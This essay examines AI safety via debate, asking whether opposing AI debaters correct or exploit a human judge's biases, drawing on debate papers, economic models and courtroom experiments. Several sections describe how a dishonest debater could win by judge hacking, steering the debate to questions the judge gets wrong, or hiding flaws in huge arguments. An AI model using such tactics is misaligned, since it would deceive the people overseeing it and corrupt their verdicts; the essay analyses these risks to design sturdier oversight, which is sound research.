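# Whether adversarial debate exposes or exploits a judge's cognitive biases

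## What is debate supposed to do for a fallible judge?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, decides which one wins. The judge does not need to know the answer or be able to work it out. The method is part of scalable oversight, a field that studies how weaker supervisors can reliably check stronger systems.

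Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. One AI adviser answers that a few days of it will do no harm, and another that it could cause a serious bleed. The patient has no medical training, so she can check neither claim. If she had only one adviser, she could only accept or reject its answer, but here each adviser has a reason to attack the other's. The cautious adviser explains that ibuprofen irritates the stomach and makes blood clot less readily, adding to the effect of the blood thinner. The reassuring one replies that this matters only at high doses. The cautious adviser then quotes the packet of ordinary tablets, which lists blood thinners among the things that raise the risk of stomach bleeding. The dispute about pharmacology now depends on a sentence that the patient can check by reading the packet.

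The same exchange could go badly. The reassuring adviser might remark that millions of people take ibuprofen every day, and the patient, who has back pain and wants to hear yes, might stop weighing the reply. Advocates of debate expect well-matched debaters to usually produce the good outcome, while critics expect debaters to learn to produce the bad one.

### The proposal and its premise

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a game in *AI safety via debate*. Both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge, who might be told to pick whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by covering for the other. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments instead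 assign the sides, which forces one debater to defend a false answer.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Lying may still be easy, as long as exposing the lie is easier. If the claim holds, the proposal's authors hope that self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, will lead to an equilibrium where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In an equilibrium, neither debater could win more often by changing only its own strategy. The authors say that whether the claim is true in any given setting is an empirical question.

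One of their examples, counting the prime numbers below some very large number, shows why refutation would be the easier job. The judge cannot do the count. But if a debater gives a false total, the opponent can ask for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range, at least one of which must also be false. The opponent points to a false one and asks for that half to be split again. With a billion numbers, after about thirty halvings the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Go is a looser analogy, in which a beginner cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can count the score once two strong players finish the game.

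Irving and colleagues make the point more generally using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as a reasonably fast procedure H that is given a question q. A judge working alone computes H(q), which covers the class of problems known as P. If an adviser supplies an argument x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x)", which make up the class NP. An opponent's reply y changes the form to "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y)", which is one level above NP. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfectly played debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE. This class includes perfect play in any competitive game of bounded length, and computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

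This is an impressive amount of help for a weak judge. However, the proof models judges as limited but free of error, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem therefore applies to a patient who lacks time or training, but not to one who reads the warning on the packet and still prefers the smoother adviser.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which programs played the two debaters and the judge. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and the judge did not. One debater claimed the true digit, the other claimed a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in total. When the six pixels were picked at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters picked them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Part of that gain comes from making the liar commit to one false digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted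 as a win for the liar, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

Debate removed most of the judge's errors, and those that remained were concentrated where the honest debater had no good reply. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were fairly scattered. Under debate, the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. "AI Safety via Debate" attributes this to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, which kept an honest debater from pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

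### Why the verdicts matter so much

A bad verdict about ibuprofen harms one patient, but in the proposal verdicts are also the reward from which the debaters learn. A debater that wins becomes more likely to argue the same way next time. After training, the system can simply state its answer without a debate. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. If that model learns a bad habit from the people it imitates, it will give rewards based on that habit in many debates.

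How much a judge's errors matter depends on their type. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Repeating a question enough times overcomes random errors, but a systematic error recurs each time, so the procedure has to reach the answer through other questions. The institute's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists likely sources of systematic error in human feedback, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots.

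Training can also teach a model to exploit such mistakes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving compared the problem to training a Go program against one opponent of fixed strength. The program learns to beat that opponent, picks up bad habits, and then loses badly to a strong player. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related argument that optimising AI-generated research leaves behind the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch. In debate, the worry is called judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect judge hacking by default when debate training doesn't restrict the players.

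In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues concede that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They argue that the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters when both are honest, would make things worse, because it would require a definition of honesty, which nobody has, and would let the pair agree on a consistent lie. In their view, safety has to come from an opponent who gains by objecting. That seems right, but an objection protects the judge only if the judge gives it the weight it deserves.

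### Irving and Askell on the human side

The 2018 proposal discussed belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable rather than whether it follows. This bias matters if a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, because the opponent may not be able to dislodge it in a short exchange. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) focuses on this kind of problem and describes debate as an amplifier. If a biased judge is willing to adjust when someone reveals the bias, the debates could end up unbiased. But if the judge welcomes statements that reinforce the bias, the debates could end up more biased than the judge was, and the best strategy for a debater might be quite malicious.

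On this view, debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for judges below it. Irving and Askell offer the threshold only as an intuition. The range of ability between failure and success could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Irving and Askell do not claim to know whether people are above the threshold, and argue that only experiments could show this.

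In 2019 AI systems could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed an experiment with two human debaters and a human judge. It would test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is an honest one. The debaters need to be skilled at deception, because ordinary people may be reluctant or clumsy liars, and honesty could beat them but still lose to a practised deceiver. The experimenter must know the true answer, and the false one must look plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts. A debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw, for example, would be useless. Liars should also not give themselves away by hesitation or tone of voice, because an AI system may show no such signs.

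One of their informal trials shows why such care is needed. Two debaters argued about a problem in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and therefore picked the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. Nobody had exploited a bias, but a tally of verdicts would have looked the same if somebody had. For the next trial, they let a judge ask questions during the debate.

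### Standing bias, induced bias and missing information

A judge can reach the wrong verdict for quite different reasons, and the evidence on debate is hard to read without keeping them apart.

A standing bias is a tendency to err that the judge brings to the debate. The standard example is confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or favouring evidence for what one already believes. A patient who has always thought of ibuprofen as harmless, for instance, remembers the reassuring adviser's points and forgets the warnings. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, as when a patient in pain demands proof of every warning and none of the reassurance. The two usually occur together, but in a patient who is convinced that the tablets are dangerous and wishes they were not, confirmation bias would favour the warnings and motivated reasoning the reassurance. Judges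 of AI advisers may also show automation bias, the assumption that a machine's answer is probably right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that even well-trained judges may start out assuming that the system is competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it.

An induced bias is an error that a debater causes by the way an argument is presented. Several well-known effects can produce one:

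- A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes from describing the same facts differently: "99 patients in 100 have no bleed" sounds safer than "one patient in 100 bleeds".
- Anchoring is the pull of an initial value or piece of information, even an irrelevant one: an adviser who opens with a risk of one in a million drags down the patient's own estimate, and it stays low after she hears a better figure.
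- Fluency is the ease with which the mind takes in a statement, which people tend to mistake for a sign of truth: "a few tablets never hurt anyone" feels truer than an accurate sentence full of drug names.
- An order effect is a change in judgment that comes from the sequence of arguments: the patient sides with whichever adviser spoke last (recency), or with whichever spoke first (primacy).

The line between standing and induced bias is not always clear. People are prone to anchoring before any debate begins, and a debater can win by repeating what the judge already believes. A workable test is what the judge would have answered before anyone spoke. An error already present in that answer is standing, even if a debater then exploits it, while the presentation induced any error that appears only under one wording or one order of speeches.

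A judge who reasons well can still reach the wrong answer because they lack information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) describes advisers who defended a wrong answer about a text by quoting passages that seemed to support it and avoiding those that would have proved it wrong. An opponent who supplies the missing passages can make the judge more accurate without correcting any bias. Experiments with information asymmetry, in which debaters see evidence hidden from the judge, are therefore better evidence that debate conveys facts than that it corrects biases.

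### What would count as exposing or exploiting a bias

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) does. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge, who can often ask questions, decides whether to accept it. In the ibuprofen case, the patient would hear only the reassuring adviser or only the cautious one. Experimenters normally assign the adviser the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always defers scores 50%, which makes consultancy fairly easy to beat. Real systems are right more than half the time, and Recchia and colleagues object that the standard version cannot show what happens when a judge knows that the system is usually correct and must catch its mistakes. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

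Debate exposes a judge's existing bias if it raises accuracy, most of all among judges who began with the wrong answer. To test this, researchers must record each judge's opinion before the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) did so with claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) arranged for roughly half their judges to hold a correct general belief about the topic and half a mistaken one, and compared debate with consultancy.

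To tell whether debate helps mistaken judges, we also need to know what it does to judges who began right. Suppose 60 of 100 judges start out wrong, and the debate is so confusing that everyone ends up guessing. Half of each group then switches, so 30 of the 60 become right and 20 of the other 40 become wrong. Accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, with all of the gain among those who began wrong, even though the debate has revealed nothing. To show that debate informs judges, the share of mistaken judges it corrects must therefore exceed the share of correct judges it misleads.

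Debate lets a debater exploit a bias if verdicts follow presentation whichever side is right. Here the natural experiment is to hold the evidence fixed, change the style of one side's speeches, and do this sometimes to the truthful side and sometimes to the other. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built such a test from detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's speeches to use, for instance, jargon or an early anchor. Their analysis sets X to +1 when side A gets this treatment, to −1 when side B does and to 0 when neither does, and then fits

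logit P(judge picks A) = α + βX,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The constant α reflects how well side A does untreated, and a positive β means that verdicts move towards the treated side. If side A would win 60% of the time with the treatment and 40% when its opponent has it, the shift is half the difference, or 10 percentage points. Because the treatment goes to the accuser of the real culprit as often as to the accuser of an innocent suspect, the truth of the accusation cannot explain the shift.

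Measuring accuracy alone would miss this kind of effect, because a trick that helps honest and dishonest debaters equally can leave the average score unchanged while deciding many individual cases. The same debate can also meet both tests, correcting judges who began wrong while still rewarding the more polished speaker. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use, so their design measures whether judges are susceptible to them, not whether debaters trained only to win would discover them on their own.

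## When should opposing arguments cancel out a judge's bias?

Advocates and critics of debate both expect each side to push the judge towards its own answer, but they disagree about the net effect. A toy model can illustrate where they disagree, though nobody has fitted it to data.

Suppose adviser A tells the patient on blood thinners that ibuprofen is risky, and adviser B tells her it is safe. Four things add up to her belief in A's answer:

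log-odds of A = e + r_A − r_B + s

Here e is the evidence she has seen, which is positive when it favours A. The terms r_A and r_B are each adviser's rhetorical pull, meaning the effect of wording, order and polish beyond the evidence, and s is her standing bias. Evidence worth +1.0 is about 2.7 times as likely to turn up if A is right as if B is right, and on its own it makes her 73% confident in A.

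| Case | e | r_A | r_B | s | Sum | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| B's pull goes unanswered | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Equal pulls | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Equal pulls, bias against A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 45% |

When two advisers are equally eloquent, their eloquence cancels out, and the patient ends up with the view she would have formed from the evidence alone. Her standing bias still affects that view, whoever speaks. To overcome it, A has to find another 1.2 units of evidence or get her to notice the bias and correct for it.

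Debaters need more than equal skill to cancel out each other's influence on the judge. If false answers tend to be simpler than true ones, and so easier to argue well, then when two copies of the same system debate, the one defending the false answer will sway the judge more.

Some biases reduce the weight a judge gives one side's evidence, rather than adding a fixed amount to the other side. A patient who wants to hear that ibuprofen is safe for her may give the warnings half their proper weight. Suppose the evidence that it is unsafe is worth 3.0 in log-odds and the evidence that it is safe is worth 2.0. She should be 73% confident that it is unsafe, but she counts 1.5 against 2.0 and ends at 38%. If a longer debate doubles the evidence on both sides, she should reach 88%, but she falls to 27%. More evidence eventually overcomes a fixed wrong belief, but it can make the error worse when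 the judge habitually discounts one side.

### What economists proved about competing advocates

Economists worked on a version of this problem long before anyone proposed debate for AI. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider a decision-maker who relies on people with a stake in the decision. They can withhold information but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they reveal. A sophisticated decision-maker may need only one of them. If the reassuring adviser says nothing about blood thinners, a suspicious patient assumes the worst, so the adviser gains nothing by staying silent. A naive patient takes the silence at face value, but she can still decide correctly if she has two informed advisers whose interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever she is about to choose wrongly, one of them has a reason to stop her and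 a fact that will change her mind.

The right decision here is the one the decision-maker would make if she knew everything. If she would misread the evidence even with all of it in front of her, competition leads her to that same misreading. The result therefore applies to missing information and doesn't show that competition corrects bias.

*Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) lets a jury start with a mistaken belief. The jurors are also naive, because they treat the evidence as a random sample even though each side shows only what helps it. For example, a jury might have to estimate how often a coin lands heads, when the true figure is 60%. One side flips the coin and reports only heads, the other flips it and reports only tails, and the jury takes the share of heads among the reports as its estimate. Every flip costs the same, so heads are cheaper to collect than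 tails. Each side stops when another report is no longer worth its cost, and at that point exactly 60% of the reports are heads. If the stakes equal the cost of 250 flips, the jury hears 36 heads and 24 tails.

If the jury has a bias equivalent to ten imaginary heads, the heads side has less to gain from further flips and stops at 26 heads. The tails side still reports 24 tails, and the estimate remains 60%. The bias saves the favoured side some money without changing the verdict. In the additive model, e has changed to offset s.

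The result is surprising but fragile. A bias worth fifty heads would lead the heads side to present no evidence and leave the estimate near 71%. If flips cost the heads side half as much as they cost its opponent, the estimate would be 75% even with an unbiased jury.

AI debate also lacks the feature that makes bias cancel out in Froeb and Kobayashi's model. An AI debater can produce another argument with almost no effort, and the rules usually fix the number of turns, so the favoured side has no reason to stop early. If each side has to make ten reports, a naive jury hears ten heads and ten tails and estimates a 50% chance of heads, however biased the coin is. With equal turns, a judge must be able to tell strong arguments from weak ones, which Froeb and Kobayashi's jurors never had to do.

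Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why opposed advocates may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator. They assume that pay can depend on the decision but not on the effort behind it. Suppose a search for reasons to expand a programme succeeds 40% of the time, and so does a separate search for reasons to cut it. If both searches succeed, or neither does, the programme stays as it is. An investigator who earns a bonus for any change has a 40% chance of the bonus after one search and 48% after two, so there is little incentive to do the second search. Paying the investigator when nothing changes would reward one who never searched. An advocate who earns the bonus only if the programme expands raises the chance of earning it from zero to 24% by searching, even against an opponent who also searches.

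Debaters who are rewarded for winning verdicts have an incentive to look for evidence. This supports the claim that debate will give the judge more evidence than a lone adviser would, but not that the judge will weigh that evidence well.

### When does telling the truth win?

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, apply game theory to debate. In their simplest model, feature debate, the world is a long list of features, and the question depends on some of them. The debaters see the whole list, give their answers, and then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge can check any single feature, so debaters gain nothing by lying about one. After the last turn the judge estimates the answer, and the debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins. They say a debate promotes truth if optimal play always leads to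 the true answer.

If the question depends on no more than N features, debate promotes truth because either debater can reveal all of them alone. This guarantee can fail when there are N + 1 relevant features. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible error, some of these questions produce an error of 1 in the worst case, and others produce an average error of one half.

Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question on which debate does badly:

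- In an unfair question, one side has more to show. If a drug is safe only when eleven conditions all hold, an honest debater with ten turns cannot establish that it is safe, and the opponent need only avoid mentioning the conditions.
- In an unstable debate, the outcome is open until the end. Whether an even number of switches are on remains unknown until someone reveals the last switch. A judge who expects most switches to be off will even feel sure after every turn and change sides after the next.
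- Distracting evidence raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater must spend a turn on the solution, or several turns if it is complicated, and the judge may run out of patience first.

They also suggest rerunning the debate with the speaking order reversed, a test that doesn't require knowing the true answer. If reversing the order greatly changes the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. In the model, the error is at least half the gap between the estimates the two orders produce.

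Debate does better when the features are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. Under Bayes' rule, the judge's log-odds are then the sum of the prior and the strength of each piece, as in the additive model without the rhetoric. Each debater presents its strongest evidence, the order doesn't matter, and the remaining error comes from evidence that neither debater had time to present.

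All these judges begin with an accurate prior and update it correctly, except that they ignore the debaters' reasons for choosing what to show. Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work and suggest modelling them with a wrong prior. Their results already indicate that a wrong prior does no harm when the debaters have time to reveal every relevant feature, unless it rules out the truth altogether, because the judge then has no unknown features to guess. When the evidence can only make an answer more or less probable, the wrong prior still affects the judge's conclusion. Debate should therefore work better with biased judges when they can settle the question by checking something, such as the wording on a packet, than when they have to weigh pros and cons.

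### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

A judge can also make mistakes when checking a claim, and a debater may be able to choose which claim she checks. A long debate often ends, as the prime-counting example did, in one small question that the judge settles alone. Suppose she answers 5% of such questions wrongly, with independent errors, and a dishonest debater can choose which of 20 questions the debate will end on. The chance that she would answer all 20 correctly is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that she would side with the dishonest debater on at least one of them. With 100 questions to choose from, that chance is above 99%.

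The judge's usual accuracy is therefore a poor guide to her accuracy in a debate. The liar has to know where she errs, but a system that learns from many thousands of verdicts has ample opportunity to find out.

The most serious objection to the hope that opposing arguments cancel is that a debater who can steer the debate can pick the question on which the judge's bias is largest. The additive model doesn't account for this because it treats the bias as a fixed number. Self-play doesn't obviously help, because the honest side gains nothing from an error that favours the false answer.

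An honest opponent still has some replies, such as controlling which question the judge finally decides. In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater chose which half of the range to open, so the liar could not pick the final question. If a lie needs two false steps, the honest debater can attack whichever one the judge will see through, and the judge would get both wrong only 0.25% of the time. The liar therefore needs a lie that depends on a single false step, at a point where the judge will not detect it.

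The honest debater can also ask the judge more questions on the same point. Suppose the liar has found one question that the judge gets wrong, and the honest debater adds two new ones. If the judge follows the majority of her three answers, she accepts the lie only when she gets at least one of the new questions wrong, which happens about 10% of the time. This requires her errors to be independent, so it fails against a systematic error, such as a belief that anything sold without a prescription is harmless. The honest debater can then only argue against the belief itself, which works only if the judge is willing to give it up.

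All these replies assume that the honest debater can find the false step. *Debate update* describes arguments so large that searching at random for a flaw is hopeless, even though a few flaws would be enough to invalidate the conclusion. An honest debater may be sure that something is wrong but unable to show where, and the judge cannot easily tell whether the debater is bluffing.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way round this. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part is. The estimator can therefore express doubt without locating the flaw. The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions aren't overturned by small changes in the estimates. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda lists a trial of this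 protocol with human participants as future work. The theory is also incomplete. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), earlier work had obtained provably correct protocols only for certain limited classes of problems. These methods also don't correct a judge who examines the flaw directly and still approves it.

### Designing debates that tolerate wrong answers

In a UK AISI post on dodging systematic errors, Geoffrey Irving explains that theoretical models of debate start from a procedure that consults people at many points. The procedure is too demanding to run in full, but the models assume that its answer would be safe. Debate is meant to reach the same answer with less work. If people give systematically wrong answers, the full procedure may itself be unsafe, and debate could then give an unsafe answer even if it matched the procedure perfectly.

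Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but does not assume that anyone knows which ones. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a claim and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob chooses any rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate consults a person on a marked question, Bob may replace the person's answer with any other.

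Letting one debater, Bob, replace answers, even with false ones, protects against lies by the other, Alice. Suppose Alice argues that ibuprofen is safe for the patient, and her case depends on the patient's mistaken belief about drugs sold without a prescription. An honest Bob can mark the questions that this belief affects and correct the answers. A dishonest Bob can replace good answers with false ones in the same way, so Alice needs a case that still holds without any small set of answers. If both debaters have unlimited ability, she can win exactly when such a case exists.

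The drawback is that some true claims lose. A commenter on the post gives the example of whether a particular computer program will ever stop. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could rewrite every one of them. A warning that depends on a single line of a packet might fail for the same reason.

Irving also points out that "a fraction ε of questions" means little until someone says which questions. People might be right on 95% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters, as in the steering argument, bring them odd questions that fall mostly within the other 5%. Developers could instead count errors among the questions that debates produce. They can observe those questions by watching the trained debaters, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly, even though a dishonest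 debater has reason to select questions that people get wrong.

Bob also cannot write down his rule, because it has to cover a vast number of possible questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it arises. Cliff would be reset every time so he cannot adapt, and the organisers would test him on sample questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

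Choosing ε is no easier, because many of the important questions have no known correct answer to compare with. The discussion under the post offers two partial solutions. Developers could have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions and count how often ordinary judges differ from them. Or they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, but this would base the margin on what still allows progress rather than on how often people err.

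Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) consider changing the judge instead of the rules. Their paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, concerns debates that split a claim into ever smaller ones. According to Carro and colleagues, who later tested juries in experiments, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this danger. The appeal is that a liar would then need a question that most of the judges get wrong, not just one of them.

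The proposal leaves open how well jurors' confidence matches their accuracy, how diverse a jury has to be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether to mix people with AI judges. Voudouris and colleagues predict that neither a majority vote nor more jurors of the same kind will remove a bias most jurors share. They hold that a jury has to withstand the worst claim a debater can bring. This is a much harder standard than being right on average, because a jury that answers 99% of questions correctly still fails if a debater can lead it to one of the others.

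## Do adversarial trials correct biased decision-makers?

Courts relied on opposing advocates long before anyone proposed the method for AI, and some of the earliest experiments on whether it helps a biased decision-maker concern trials. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) divides most legal systems into an adversarial tradition (including the United States, Britain and India) and an inquisitorial one (including France, Italy and Latin America), though most countries mix the two.

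The main difference here between inquisitorial and adversarial trials is who questions the witnesses. According to *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975), an inquisitorial trial judge reads the case file beforehand, lets each witness tell their story, and then asks most of the questions. In an adversarial trial, each party calls its own witnesses, often after preparing them in a lawyer's office, and cross-examines the other side's. The trial judge or jury mostly listens, as the judge of an AI debate does.

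Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, argued that opposing advocates restrain a human tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". He thought that a person who investigates alone soon recognises a familiar kind of case and stops looking closely, while two advocates keep rival interpretations open until all the evidence is in. Damaska partly agrees. He argues that an inquisitorial trial judge needs a provisional theory of the case to ask useful questions, and may then show confirmation bias by being more receptive to answers that fit it. A passive listener can suspend judgment for longer. But he adds that much of what even experimental psychologists say on this point is intuition.

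### The 1972 experiment

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind tested Fuller's claim directly in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). They wrote a case about a tavern brawl in which a man responded to an assault with force, and asked panels of college students whether he had acted in lawful self-defence. The evidence consisted of fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that the force was justified and half suggesting that it was not.

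To create a bias, the experimenters read half the students a series of other cases, most of which involved an unlawful act. These students came to the brawl case expecting guilt. In the inquisitorial version, one person read out all fifty statements. In the adversarial version, a "prosecutor" read the damaging ones and a "defence counsel" read the favourable ones. The experimenters also varied whether the damaging or the favourable statements came first.

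Hearing one presenter or two made no significant difference to students without the planted expectation. Students biased by that expectation found the defendant guilty significantly more often when they heard only one. Damaska, and Diamond and Zeisel in their 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice*, report the direction of this effect but not its size, so they do not show how much of the bias the second presenter removed.

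Both groups heard the same fifty facts, so extra information cannot explain the difference. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners expect advocates to be partial and so discount what they say, but assume a lone presenter is balanced and so listen less critically. The timing fits this explanation, because the gap was widest partway through, when biased students had heard only the damaging facts. The defence had not yet responded, so rebuttal could not have protected the students who heard a prosecutor. They may have been more cautious because they knew the speaker was partisan, or that another speaker was still to come.

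The experiment therefore shows that adversarial presentation can weaken a standing bias, in this case an expectation of guilt, but it does not show the same for induced bias. The side that presented last had more influence on the verdict (a recency effect).

The experiment also doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate, because the case had no correct answer. Damaska points out that the students who followed their bias might have been right. The "bias" came from hearing how similar cases had turned out, which a sensible person might treat as evidence. He also distinguishes reducing wrongful convictions from reducing errors overall. Suppose 80 of 100 defendants in close cases are guilty. A panel that convicts everyone makes 20 errors, all wrongful convictions. A panel that ignores the high rate of guilt and tosses a coin convicts only about 10 innocent people but acquits about 40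 guilty ones, making about 50 errors in total.

Bias also has an unusually large effect when the evidence is evenly balanced. Damaska compares the students to Buridan's donkey, which needs a push to choose between two equal haystacks. He suggests that even biased students might have reached the same verdicts with one presenter as with two if the experimenters had told them to convict only when guilt was beyond reasonable doubt.

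His main complaint is that the experiment did not compare adversarial and inquisitorial trials. The students took the fifty facts as true, nobody questioned a witness, and the students stayed passive in both versions, although active questioning by the decision-maker is the essence of the inquisitorial method. He thinks the result supports only the narrower claim that, in close cases, a summary of the facts by two opposed speakers counteracts an expectation of guilt better than a summary by one.

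Diamond and Zeisel doubt that college students can stand in for adult citizens, and they object when Thibaut and Walker use such studies to recommend adversarial hearings on disability benefits and student suspensions. The short case is probably a more serious limitation than the student sample. An expectation planted just before the evidence is likely to be easier to change than a belief held for years, and fifty brief statements are much easier to follow than the testimony real jurors use to reach a verdict.

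In one respect, though, the experiment was a harder test of the adversarial format than most research on AI debate. Its single presenter read out the facts on both sides, so two presenters could not do better merely by adding the other side's facts. Debate can gain that advantage over consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one side.

### What advocates do to the evidence

The students in 1972 received facts that had already been prepared. In a real trial, advocates decide which facts to look for and which to present, and they may change the evidence while handling it.

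Defenders of the adversarial system have long claimed that partisan investigators uncover more facts. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this claim with 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in a case about a brawl. The students used points to buy facts, and each new fact required more points than the last. "Client-centred" lawyers earned more if their client won. "Court-centred" lawyers were told to help the trial judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a lawyer found were favourable.

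Client-centred lawyers searched for more facts than court-centred lawyers only when the evidence was against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, they bought an average of 26 facts, compared with about 20 for court-centred lawyers. When half or more of the facts were favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. A pair of client-centred lawyers also passed on no more facts in total than a pair of court-centred lawyers.

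The mix of facts did change. Client-centred lawyers passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while court-centred lawyers passed on roughly the mix they had found. Lind and colleagues worked out what a trial judge would have heard from different pairs:

| Pair of lawyers | Presented when the facts found split 50–50 | Presented when the facts found split 25–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Both court-centred | about 50–50 | about 25–75 |
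| Both client-centred | about 50–50 | about 36–64 |
| One of each (client-centred lawyer's share first) | 60–40 | about 33–67 |

A partisan facing a neutral lawyer gained an advantage whatever the evidence. When the facts already favoured the partisan's client by 75 to 25, the facts the trial judge heard favoured the client by 88 to 12. Two opposing partisans prevented this exaggeration, but they made the weaker side's case look better than it was.

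This tilt came from how many facts each side bought. When both lawyers were client-centred, the disadvantaged ones bought 27.5 facts on average and the advantaged ones 17. If each had presented only the helpful facts, the trial judge would have heard about 7 for the disadvantaged side and 13 for the advantaged side, a 35–65 split that is close to the actual one. The advantaged side stopped buying early, much as the favoured side does in Froeb and Kobayashi's model.

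Lind and colleagues see a benefit in giving the losing side a reason to keep looking for facts, since the first facts an investigator finds may be unrepresentative. They acknowledge that if the early facts are representative, further searching will make the stronger party's case appear weaker than it is. Working lawyers may also behave differently from the students, who had a single case to win or lose. Diamond and Zeisel suspect that a lawyer with many clients might put less effort into an unpromising case and turn to one that is easier to win.

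Advocates can also alter testimony before the decision-maker hears it. In *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, Sheppard and Vidmar (1980) showed undergraduates a film of a fight. Another student, playing either a lawyer for one of the parties or a nonadversary lawyer, then interviewed each witness. The witnesses testified a week after seeing the fight. In both studies, with 52 and 51 witnesses, those interviewed by a partisan lawyer tended to slant their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The slant also affected how adjudicators saw the facts and assigned responsibility.

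The effect depended on the interviewer. Partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate people, often obtained testimony that hurt their own clients. Sheppard and Vidmar expect trained lawyers to be more persuasive than the students in their study, though they note that real courts may have safeguards. Damaska had described how such an effect could arise without dishonesty, when witnesses fill gaps in their memory with whatever fits the lawyer's expectations and later experience the additions as genuine recollections.

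Distorted testimony from a witness who sincerely misremembers is harder to resist than a biased speech, because the witness gives listeners no warning. The listeners in 1972 could discount a prosecutor because they knew what a prosecutor was trying to do.

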